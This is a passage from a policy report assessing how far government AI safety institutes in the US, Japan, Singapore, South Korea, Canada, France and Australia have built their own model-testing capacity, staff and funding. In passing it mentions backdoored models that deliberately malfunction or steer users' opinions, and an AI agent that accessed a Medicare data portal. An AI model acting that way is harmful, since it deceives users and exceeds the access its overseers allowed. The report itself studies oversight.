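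The centre took its present name in the autumn to match "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, around the same time, the White House asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the centre's findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money.

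So far the White House Accord of 29 September, a voluntary safety pact with leading AI companies, has not given the centre a clear role. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the June order's testing framework, despite having reached an agreement with the nonprofit that sued for them.

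### What Congress might add

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law, so that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it alone. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee passed it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, about $8 million a year less than the administration had requested. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

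Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. If the cap stayed low, it could matter more than the budget, because the centre would have to buy in skills it could otherwise build. Obernolte is also leading a draft with Representative Lori Trahan that would combine the centre's legal status with rules for advanced models and limits on state AI laws. A separate bill published by Representative Lieu's office opens with a section on the centre. None of these proposals has given the centre any money or staff.

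### Gain, drift or loss?

Between late 2024 and May 2026, the US institute became more capable in most of the ways that outsiders can observe. It reached agreements with three more developers, finished dozens of evaluations and learned to assess a new Chinese model within weeks. Its appropriation barely changed, so the loan, help from partners and growing experience probably explain much of this growth. "Recoupling" is the wrong word for it, because the institute was already testing models a year after its founding.

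The institute's purpose shifted during the same period. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments among the centre's duties. Yet four of its six duties still involve evaluations, particularly of cyber, biological and chemical risks, which were also within the earlier institute's remit. The change affected which models are tested and how the results are used more than the skills testers need.

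The centre has also lost technical capacity since June 2026. That capacity includes being able to publish evaluations, and the centre can no longer decide for itself to publish them. It may still be testing as much as before. In September the White House wanted American tests of new models to come before British ones, but the NSA or another agency could have done the American tests.

It is also uncertain whether the tests change anything. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes. An agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, might give the centre more influence, because officials could use its evaluations when choosing AI systems. If Congress grants the 2027 request and the restrictions on publishing remain, the centre could more than double its staff and test many more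 models, but outsiders would still learn little about the results.

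## Is Japan's institute learning to run its own evaluations?

In April 2026 the Japanese government stated in writing that the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), then two years old, could not evaluate AI models by itself. The British and American institutes were testing models early on, so they don't show whether an institute that starts without that ability can gain it later. J-AISI might show this, because the Japanese government has described the gap and put up money to close it.

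The statement comes from the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft paper on how to strengthen the institute. The Cabinet Office coordinates AI policy across the ministries and leads the council that sets policy for J-AISI. Meyer and Rowan expected governments to avoid examining bodies they control closely, so a review this blunt is unusual.

### What the Cabinet Office found

The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also held posts at its host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The Cabinet Office did not say how many staff held second posts or how many were evaluators. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo Holdings.

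The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the resources and organisation to build its own evaluation tools or run its own tests. Institutes in other countries had dedicated test environments and computing power, and tested advanced models before release. J-AISI also did no security checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, or for models that deliberately malfunction or steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, and wrote that the institute had produced only guides for companies, such as one on evaluating AI systems and another on red teaming.

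Two of the institute's products look more technical, but other organisations made them. The National Institute of Informatics prepared a dataset for making Japanese-language models' answers safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. Contractors including the electronics company NEC built a tool that automatically checks whether a model gives harmful answers, and J-AISI published it under its own name too.

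The contractors' tool is probably the open-source evaluation program that J-AISI released in September 2025. J-AISI's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), introduces that program with the words "we developed" and mentions no contractor, so anyone who read only the report would credit the institute's staff with the work. The staff may well have specified and supervised it, which takes some skill, but less than building it.

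In *JAI-Trust*, a presentation from May, Murakami (2026) explained that the tool runs tests with existing open-source programs such as Britain's Inspect and adds questions based on J-AISI's own guides. Reusing Inspect makes sense, since there is little point in paying for a second program that does the same job. But some of the Japanese additions are checklist items, such as whether a company tracks where its data came from, which an assessor can answer without running a model.

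The Cabinet Office may have been slightly too harsh. It was arguing for a larger institute and a share in supervising it, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses. The institute also had a little practical experience. It took part in the international network's joint tests, and the 2025 revision of its red-teaming guide drew on a trial with a prototype AI system. Still, the annual report supports the Cabinet Office's main point. It lists in-house evaluation under future directions and says the institute "will start building" an environment for it.

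J-AISI is arguably carrying out its official duties when it writes guides on evaluation. Those duties are to conduct surveys, consider standards, study evaluation methods and cooperate with institutes abroad, and none of them requires it to test a model. Yet the Cabinet Office also describes J-AISI as a public third party that verifies whether AI is safe and reliable. The government therefore claimed a role for the institute without giving it the duties and means to match, which is closer to symbolic adoption than to staff ignoring their mandate.

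### Pay limits and a "virtual organization"

J-AISI attributes its difficulties to more than its budget. In March 2026 it had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in six teams. Only the technology team had "technical verification" among its listed tasks, alongside surveys, guides and international coordination. If the staff were evenly divided, that team would have had about five people.

The annual report says that AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and that civil-service pay limits make them harder to recruit. The British institute pays above the usual civil-service rates for this reason.

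The report also calls J-AISI a "virtual organization". Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in it, and staff must follow several sets of rules on handling information. These layers of governance make it hard for J-AISI to respond quickly. They could also seriously hamper testing, because a developer that lends out an unreleased model will want to know who can see it and whose computers it will run on, and an institute with several information policies may struggle to give a simple answer. The Cabinet Office seems to have had a similar concern, since it plans to use Japan's security clearance system to protect information.

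J-AISI also had little authority over the laboratories that already had the expertise. The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute had not become their "control tower" and simply used their results. When officials consulted the laboratories and ministries in March 2026, the comments included a request for a regular forum where the partner organisations could speak frankly, and a warning that the institute should set priorities its resources and schedule would allow.

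### Sixty, one hundred or two hundred staff

The government had begun planning a larger institute several months before the Cabinet Office's paper. On 12 December 2025, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported that the draft of Japan's first AI Basic Plan called for doubling the staff "immediately" from about 30.

A week later, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published urgent proposals. It wanted developers around the world to ask J-AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release. The institute would rely on other agencies and companies at first and build its own capacity later. The subcommittee told the government to use the British institute as its benchmark and to expand J-AISI to 60 staff quickly. It also proposed that every ministry send people and that J-AISI be free to pay experts more than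 civil servants earn.

On the same day, 19 December, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, the same as Britain. That target is now the best-known part of the plan, but the Cabinet Office's roadmap gives no date for reaching it. Under the roadmap, the institute would grow to 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by the end of fiscal 2028, in March 2029.

Even with 200 staff, Japan's institute might not match Britain's. By the Cabinet Office's count, only 90 of the British institute's roughly 200 staff were specialists. Japan's institute could reach the same total with far fewer evaluators if it filled most of the new posts with administrators.

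The plan for secondees suggests that this is a real risk. The Cabinet Office was asking ministries to lend about 13 mid-level officials for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. It divided the posts as follows:

| Work | Posts |
|---|---|
| Running the institute: planning, accounts, contracts, personnel | 3 |
| Liaison with institutes abroad | 1 |
| Guidelines for health care, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
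| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveys of how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

None of these descriptions mentions testing models. The three security posts come closest, but they could involve only collecting reports and talking to other ministries. If the 13 secondees count towards the 60, they would make up about 43% of the roughly 30 extra people, and J-AISI would have to replace them every year or two to stay the same size.

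That would leave about 17 places for other recruits. The Cabinet Office said the institute was hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers, for its expansion. Seventeen new evaluators would be a big change for an institute that could not run its own tests, so the plan could still work if the institute can recruit them, even though most of the secondees would do something else.

### What 23 times the money pays for

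Money is the strongest evidence that the government was serious. Japan often adds to its annual budget partway through the year with a supplementary budget. The one for fiscal 2024 gave J-AISI ¥380 million, and the one for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it:

¥8,800 million ÷ ¥380 million ≈ 23.

At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's paper, ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million, not far below the estimated £50 million a year the British institute had in 2024. J-AISI's funding also grew much faster than AI spending overall. The Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* puts all AI measures in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget at ¥438 billion, compared with ¥165.3 billion a year earlier, so J-AISI's share rose from about 0.2% to 2%.

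But the institute will not do 23 times as much testing, because much of the money passes through it to private companies. Under the economy ministry's January spending plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry, which gives it to IPA as a grant for J-AISI. J-AISI then commissions private companies to carry out the surveys, prepare the datasets and develop the tools.

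The ministry also set targets for this work, which runs until March 2027: one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of the newest AI systems, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. An institute could meet all of these targets without testing any advanced models. The Cabinet Office planned to use some of the rest of the ¥8.8 billion to commission a national laboratory, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

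Some of the spending could help J-AISI test models later. The Cabinet Office's list includes evaluation methods, computing power and a dedicated test environment. However, the office describes the work on testing advanced models before release as a study to prepare for such an environment. The list does not give the cost of each item.

The new staff are likely to need only a small share of the ¥8.8 billion. If each of 30 recruits cost ¥20 million a year, an invented figure, together they would cost ¥600 million, or roughly 7% of the total. The government could therefore afford to double the staff several times over, and the obstacle to hiring is more likely to be pay rules and a shortage of candidates than money.

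A supplementary budget is also a poor basis for permanent jobs, because the next one may include nothing for the institute. The regular budget looked much smaller. The Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について* listed a fiscal 2026 request of what appears to be ¥680 million for security work on AI agents by J-AISI and its partners, about a thirteenth of the supplementary sum.

### The agreement with Anthropic

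J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the two sides would share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring abilities and risks, and exchange views on where AI is heading.

The list does not include access to models. The summary covers only the main points, so the full memorandum might say more, but later events suggest that it brought no early access. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still described evaluating new products from companies with such agreements as a future activity for J-AISI. That month Anthropic gave Mythos to the British institute but not to J-AISI, which had signed its agreement almost six months earlier. In May, Murakami used Mythos as an example of why the cyber abilities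 of AI models need practical testing, and noted that the British institute was already doing such tests.

Anthropic may not have thought it worth sharing a sensitive model with an institute that had no test environment. If so, J-AISI needs to build its capacity before asking for access. The agreement could still help it build that capacity if Anthropic's engineers advise on how to design tests.

It also had other uses for both sides. Takaichi thanked Anthropic for agreeing to work with the institute, help the government use AI and support Japanese start-ups. She also said she hoped the company would invest more in Japan. The government would not need a model ready to test to want any of this.

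### What had changed by late 2026

The table lists the main promises alongside what the government and the institute later reported. A dash means the official papers from 2026 record no result.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 staff | March 2027 | About 30 in March 2026; growth still a plan in May |
| 100 staff | March 2029 | Not yet due |
| 200 staff | No date | Roadmap stops at 100 |
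| About 13 secondees | July 2026 | — |
| ¥8.8 billion | Fiscal 2025 | In the supplementary budget, with a transfer to the economy ministry set for 30 January 2026 |
| Higher and more flexible pay | No date | Pay limits still an obstacle in March 2026 |
| Test environment and computing power | From fiscal 2026 | Still in preparation in July 2026 |
| Tests of advanced models for misuse | After the test environment | No results for a named model in J-AISI's July presentation |
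| Cabinet Office as joint supervisor | No date | Economy ministry and Digital Agency still in charge in July 2026 |
| Stable yearly funding | No date | — |

J-AISI had until March 2027 to reach 60 staff, so it had not missed its deadline. But the first Basic Plan's timing for the expansion, "immediately", was plainly too optimistic. The Cabinet approved the plan on 23 December 2025, and five months later Murakami was still describing the expansion as a future step.

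The lack of tests is consistent with the government's roadmap, which puts building a test environment first and evaluations second, and did not call for results by autumn 2026. The planned evaluations cover subjects including chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. But the schedule is slow for this field. When it ends in March 2029, J-AISI will be five years old, and the models it was planning to test in 2026 will be long out of date.

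The institute had reorganised from six teams into three by 1 July, and one of them is now responsible for evaluation and research (J-AISI, 2026). The change makes it clearer which team is responsible for testing, but it doesn't show how many people work there, and most of the products in the institute's presentation of that date were still guides.

The legal changes were further behind. The party had asked for the Cabinet Office to supervise J-AISI jointly with the economy ministry, and for both to fund it every year. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, an earlier paper on how to respond to the party's proposals, listed this as a medium- or long-term task because it requires a change in the law. It listed new pay rules as a short-term task, since the ministry and IPA could adjust them without waiting for parliament.

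Japan's AI Act, which took full effect in September 2025, requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. But the Cabinet Office planned to test the new products of companies that had signed agreements with J-AISI, so in practice the institute would depend on developers' consent, as the British institute does. In July 2026 the government promised to keep the act under review because of the risks from advanced models.

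That promise is in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which replaced the first plan after only about half a year. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government drafted the revision with Mythos and the growing threat of AI cyberattacks in mind. The new plan puts J-AISI at the centre of the country's technical evaluation and calls for it to evaluate models' cybersecurity performance. It also calls for more staff with technical expertise but gives no number, whereas the first plan promised to double the total. Without a number, critics will find it harder to show that the government has fallen short.

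The plan includes a new commitment to set up a way of making sure that evaluation results lead to changes in ministries' rules, guidelines and operations. This could matter more than another staffing target. If it works, it would guard against means–ends decoupling, but it will have little effect until J-AISI produces some results.

The next budget might give the institute steadier funding. Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reported in August that Takaichi wanted to end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets, and that the ministry would move such spending into its regular request. J-AISI could benefit because its big increase came from a supplementary budget. The ministry's total of ¥7.7 trillion does not show how much the institute would get, and a request can shrink before parliament votes on it.

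J-AISI was also making more technical contacts abroad. On 8 and 9 October it held its first joint technical workshop with the South Korean institute (Akinai, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). About 30 researchers and engineers from the two countries took part, and the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on red teaming systems that handle images as well as text. Such meetings are an easy way to learn, but they don't replace running tests.

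The most concrete progress on testing was at one of J-AISI's partners, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). On 14 October, NICT announced a project with the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet to launch a system that continually tests generative AI models with borderline questions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤* (2026). The three organisations hope to have it running in fiscal 2027.

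This fits what the Cabinet Office calls the "Japan model", in which companies and research institutes build the benchmarks and the government uses them to make its own evaluations. That may be quicker than copying Britain for a country with strong laboratories and a small institute. But J-AISI would still need evaluators who can choose the tests, run them on a new model and explain a surprising score. Without them, it would publish other people's work under its own name, as it did with the dataset and the tool that the Cabinet Office criticised in April.

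## What have Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia built?

Other institutes, like Japan's, rely on laboratories that already existed. Singapore designated a university research centre as its institute, and South Korea put its institute inside a state research organisation. Canada pays outside researchers, while France coordinates existing agencies. Australia created a new team inside a ministry, though it also works with partners. Relying on existing expertise helps a new institute start faster but makes it harder to tell what its own staff can do.

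South Korea's institute has the clearest testing record of the five, having evaluated 42 models by August 2026. There is much less evidence that the other four design and run tests themselves.

### Singapore: research before the title

The Digital Trust Centre was founded at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022, almost two years before it became Singapore's AI safety institute. It began with S$50 million for research on "trust technologies" from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* gives as examples methods for analysing data while keeping it private and for verifying and explaining how an AI system performs. Singapore had also launched A.I. Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to show that their AI systems are responsible. Testing an advanced model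 for dangerous abilities is harder, but it also requires people who can design tests.

IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The day before, leaders at the Seoul summit had announced their ambition to form a network. Any capacity the centre had when it was designated came from its earlier work. The centre put testing and evaluation first among the institute's initial areas of interest, ahead of safe model design, content assurance and governance.

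CFG observed in 2024 that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, but did not name the model or the testers. The testers may not have worked at the centre, because the Singapore AI Safety Institute is a partnership between the centre and IMDA. For example, the institute's website lists a November 2024 event that IMDA held with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit.

Two recent estimates of the institute's budget are probably the same figure. The blogger at veda.ng gives S$10 million a year, based on unnamed write-ups. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, gives about A$11 million, which is roughly the same amount. It is also what the 2022 grant would provide each year if the centre spread it evenly over five years:

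S$50 million ÷ 5 = S$10 million.

This may be a coincidence, since veda.ng lists the yearly budget separately from the grant. If it isn't, the centre got no new money with the title, and the grant will run out in 2027.

Soon after the designation, the institute was discussing joint research, shared methods and training with its British and American counterparts, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*. Such cooperation would not in itself give it computing power or access to a developer's unreleased models. Singapore has since led some of the network's multilingual tests with Britain, which suggests that it has capable evaluators. But it had expertise in testing before 2024, so this is weak evidence that its technical capacity has grown.

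### South Korea: from eight borrowed staff to 42 models

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state research organisation. It started with eight ETRI employees on loan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The plan was to have 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Kim, the director, stressed that the institute was not a regulator and promised it would not hinder Korean AI companies expanding abroad.

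The institute borrowed its few staff from a technical research organisation, so they were more likely to know how to run a test than the ministry officials whom Japan planned to borrow in 2026. Even so, an observer in 2024 could easily have thought the institute was symbolic, because its staff were few and borrowed and its director was reassuring the industry.

South Korea's institute gained its legal basis after it opened. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the institute was already open when the National Assembly passed the act in December 2024. The act, which provides for an AI safety institute, took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD. The American centre still has no such basis in law.

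By 6 August 2026 the Korea AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, according to science ministry figures in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). That is two a month since it opened, compared with a little over one a month in the British institute's first two years. The Korean institute's *AI Safety Assessment* describes a broad programme that includes building test infrastructure and defining risks that need national attention, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

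The number of models does not show how thorough the tests were. Evaluators can put a standard set of questions to a public model fairly quickly, while simulating an attack on a company's network takes much more preparation. The ministry told the newspaper that the institute also tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not say how. The total might also include models that the institute tested jointly with others. Even so, an institute that has evaluated 42 models has probably developed a routine for testing them.

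The ministry was less convincing when it compared South Korea with other countries. It told Money Today that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It credited Britain with only two joint projects with the United States, and said that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published none. The Korean institute had published its results for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. But the British institute had published findings on Anthropic's Mythos in April, and the American centre had assessed several Chinese models. The same article also describes a British report on an OpenAI model. The ministry may be right about the other six, but its statement alone doesn't establish that.

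No developer has given the institute a model to test before release. According to the newspaper, South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for this, and the ministry, when asked, did not say whether it would introduce an American-style system. A law is not strictly necessary, since the British institute tests unreleased models with the companies' consent. Without early access, the Korean institute can find problems only after the public has started using a model.

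South Korea's national AI budget covers more than its safety institute. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) puts the national total for 2026 at 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion), nearly three times the previous year's. The government also plans to secure 260,000 advanced chips. For 2027, the science ministry proposed about 9.4 trillion won, half of it to develop a homegrown model, according to Financial News' *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing 'Global Frontier AI'* (2026).

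These sums pay mainly for building AI. If the institute received 0.1% of the 2026 total, it would have $6.7 million, about two-thirds of the American centre's yearly appropriation. The national figures don't show whether it gets that much, or any of the chips. Veda.ng looked for a single page with both the institute's headcount and the money it had received, but found none.

There is some direct evidence that the institute's budget grew. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Kim told the news service MLex in October 2025 that the institute would have "sharply increased funding in 2026". He planned to use the money to expand testing and work more closely with groups such as Scale AI, which also builds tests for the American centre. The ministry gave its figure of 42 models ten months later, but without yearly totals it is impossible to say how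 much the new money sped up the work.

### Canada: a research funder that plans to test

Canada already had plenty of AI expertise when it launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. It could draw on the National Research Council, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and Vector in Toronto. The government had promised C$50 million over five years for the safety institute in April 2024.

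According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, a dedicated office inside the department handles the institute's policy coordination and international relations. Most research takes place elsewhere, in two streams. CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The council's stream had 13 projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, autonomous AI agents and benchmarks for evaluating models.

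CIFAR's share is C$27 million. If that comes out of the original C$50 million, as seems likely, C$23 million remains for everything else, including the office and the council's projects. That would be C$4.6 million a year over five years.

Canada has distributed the money slowly. CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, about 9% of its C$27 million (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). In July 2025 the government announced another C$1 million for the British institute's alignment research project (Government of Canada, 2025). That money supports four Canadian research projects, each of which can receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

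These awards total C$3.4 million, or about 13% of CIFAR's C$27 million share. Actual spending should be higher, because CIFAR's share also helps the three national institutes hire staff scientists who study AI safety, according to a report at the launch by The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The C$3.4 million also excludes spending by the department's own office and the National Research Council. Veda.ng could not find a clear public record of the whole institute's spending, and neither the briefing note nor the institute's website gives its number of staff.

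CIFAR counts more than 55 experts in its programme, but the government does not employ them as evaluators. They can choose subjects that a government tester might never need, and an academic project usually ends with a paper instead of a test that someone repeats on the next model. For one of the programme's projects, the Vector Institute did test on a larger scale, studying the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Canada therefore has people who can evaluate models, but they work at Vector.

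The department's briefing mentions a memorandum with Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of large language models, on safety research and testing. The institute's dealings with OpenAI after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 are more revealing. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not alerted the police. On 10 April the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Twenty days later he corrected himself and said the institute was still working to obtain access, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

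The institute could learn from OpenAI's safety protocols when the company is supposed to contact the police, but evaluators would need to test ChatGPT to learn how it responds to someone who is planning violence. The episode shows that the government now expects the institute to investigate a serious incident, which is a different job from awarding grants.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, twenty months after its launch. The post advises evaluators on what to disclose about their tests. It could be useful to other testers, but it reports no new results for a particular model. On its website, the institute mentions in-house expertise and joint testing with other countries, so its staff may have done more than they have published.

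In June the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced a national AI strategy that includes expanding the institute's ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". According to *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, by the law firm Blakes, the government intends to invest C$50 million in the expansion. That is the same amount as in 2024, so it may not be new money. If it is new and most of it pays for permanent evaluators, Canada's institute could become much more like Britain's. If the department divides it as it did the first C$50 million, more than half will go to outside researchers.

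### France: a sound design or a label?

France also started with laboratories. In 2024 Inria, which specialises in computer science, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, formed the country's AI Evaluation Center. Both are public research bodies. According to CFG, the centre was to develop new evaluations, provide the infrastructure to run them and organise a recurring evaluation campaign. CFG could not establish how much money the centre had.

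In February 2025 the French government announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA), according to the French trade publication ActuIA. INESIA coordinates existing public bodies that already had evaluators. Its own staff is far smaller than the number of people who work on AI at LNE and Inria, but counting only the coordinators would leave out most of France's testers.

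There is a good case for this design. LNE already tests products professionally, and its engineers have permanent jobs. A new institute would have to compete with LNE, Inria and the AI companies for the same small group of specialists. Coordination can also combine skills that no single agency has, such as a security agency's knowledge of cyberattacks and a laboratory's experience of measurement.

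Like France's INESIA, Japan's J-AISI connects many agencies, and it makes decisions slowly and has little control over its partners' work. INESIA could have the same problems if its members keep their own priorities, budgets and rules on handling information. A developer that wants to give INESIA temporary access to a model would then have to negotiate with several agencies, and no one could order a test when a new model appears.

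INESIA should get credit for evaluations that its members would not have done without it. A report from LNE alone would be evidence of LNE's skill. Better evidence of INESIA's own capacity would be a test for which it chose the question, signed the access agreement and combined evaluators from two agencies.

INESIA's funding is hard to trace in France's budget papers. The French Senate lists 18 additional posts in 2026 for the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, which helps to steer INESIA. Those posts cover the whole secretariat, which has many other duties, so they should not be counted as 18 new evaluators.

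INESIA's 2026 paper for the network, on evaluating models with scarce resources, is the clearest sign of technical work. Its subject suggests that the French evaluators have faced such shortages themselves. Such advice can come from real practice, but it cannot replace results on a named model. INESIA is less than two years old, and on this evidence it could be either a sensible way to organise existing talent or little more than a new name for it.

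### Australia: eighteen months without an institute

Australia signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and joined the network without an institute. Senator David Pocock criticised the industry minister, Ed Husic, for creating temporary expert groups instead of a lasting body, according to a press release on Medianet. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, Pocock called an Australian one "very doable". Australian researchers took part in the network's joint tests, so the country had some evaluators before it had an organisation for them.

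The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million over four years. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the institute's role would include ensuring that AI companies complied with Australian law. The institute that opened advises regulators but has no regulatory powers. It replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was expected to develop mandatory safety rules. The government was therefore retreating from regulation when it created the institute, and ministers may have liked the institute as a sign that they were still acting.

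The hiring plans were more substantial than that might suggest. *Join the founding team*, a post on an online forum, describes a first hiring round that mostly closed on 18 January 2026 and included research scientists and engineers as well as senior managers. The personal blog hey.paris quotes job advertisements covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. According to the blog, testing models after their worldwide release may be of limited use to a country that imports them, but Australia could specialise in problems that foreign testers overlook, such as how models handle Indigenous names and regional accents.

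Kate Conroy became the institute's first confirmed member in May, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026). She is a philosopher who has worked on the ethics and risks of military AI, and she was still leading the air force's work on responsible AI at the time. Her title is general manager for AI governance, so the institute may be only part of her job in the department. The government did not publicly announce her appointment, which Pocock questioned in the Senate. It probably would have announced the appointment if it were interested only in publicity.

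The institute opened on 2 June, as Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reported. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, gives its budget for the financial year that was about to end as A$3.5 million. This leaves an average of A$8.8 million for each of the next three years:

(A$29.9 million − A$3.5 million) ÷ 3 = A$8.8 million.

If each employee cost A$300,000 a year, a figure assumed for illustration, the institute's annual funding would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing power or outside projects. The minister, Tim Ayres, told the Senate committee that the institute was still recruiting and would "get stronger and better over time".

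Others wanted a much larger budget. An opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, proposed up to A$100 million a year, about 13 times the planned average. ADM+S reported strong support for a much higher budget at the mid-year Australian AI Safety Forum. Toby Walsh, a leading Australian AI researcher, told ABC News that the funding would make it hard to provide meaningful support. This is harder because the institute's remit covers both the abilities of advanced models and the everyday harm AI does at work, in finance and in public services.

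Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, gave a more confident account in his speech *AI Safety Forum*. He said the institute was "already testing frontier AI models with technical partners" in its first month. Its team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. It was also working with the nonprofit Gradient Institute to study how AI agents affect one another, and supporting alignment research led by CSIRO, the national science agency.

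The staff's experience is encouraging, but "with technical partners" does not make clear who chose the tests and ran the models. Australia's AI Safety Institute names CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, among its partners. Both have far more technical staff than a new office in a ministry. The institute also has memorandums with advanced AI developers, but on its website it does not name the developers or say whether they will share unreleased models. In May it gained access to the British and Canadian institutes' methods and expertise through two further agreements, which should help it avoid some early mistakes.

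The Australian institute's place in government could soon change. iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* describes a new office to coordinate regulation. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that later in 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A regulator might give the institute's tests more influence, but it might also compete with the institute for evaluators.

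### A verdict on each institute

Of the five, only South Korea has good evidence of a gain, and that evidence relies heavily on the ministry's own count. Singapore and Canada are harder to judge. "Unchanged" in the table means there is no firm evidence that the institute itself can test more than it could at the start. Singapore started with real expertise, while Canada had a strong research community and still appears to rely on it. Either assessment could change if the institute published a series of its own evaluations.

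None of these sources counts evaluators separately, so the staff column does not either. The sources also do not show how much computing power any of the five institutes controls. A dash marks other missing details.

| Institute | Staff | Money | Developer access | Independent testing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | — | S$50 million grant in 2022; later estimates of about S$10 million a year | — | Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model by 2024, but CFG does not name the testers | Unchanged |
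| South Korea | Eight on loan in 2024; about 30 planned | Director expected a sharp increase for 2026 | No models before release | 42 models evaluated by August 2026; results published for Kanana | Gained |
| Canada | — | C$50 million over five years; C$50 million for expansion promised in 2026 | Memorandum with Cohere; access to OpenAI's protocols incomplete in April 2026 | Advice on reporting evaluations, but no results of its own for a named model | Unchanged |
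| France | — | — | — | Paper on evaluating with scarce resources | Too early to tell |
| Australia | First confirmed member in May 2026; still recruiting in June | A$29.9 million over four years | Memorandums with unnamed developers | Testing with partners since June 2026 | Too early to tell |

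## Have India's and Kenya's institutes gained means of their own?

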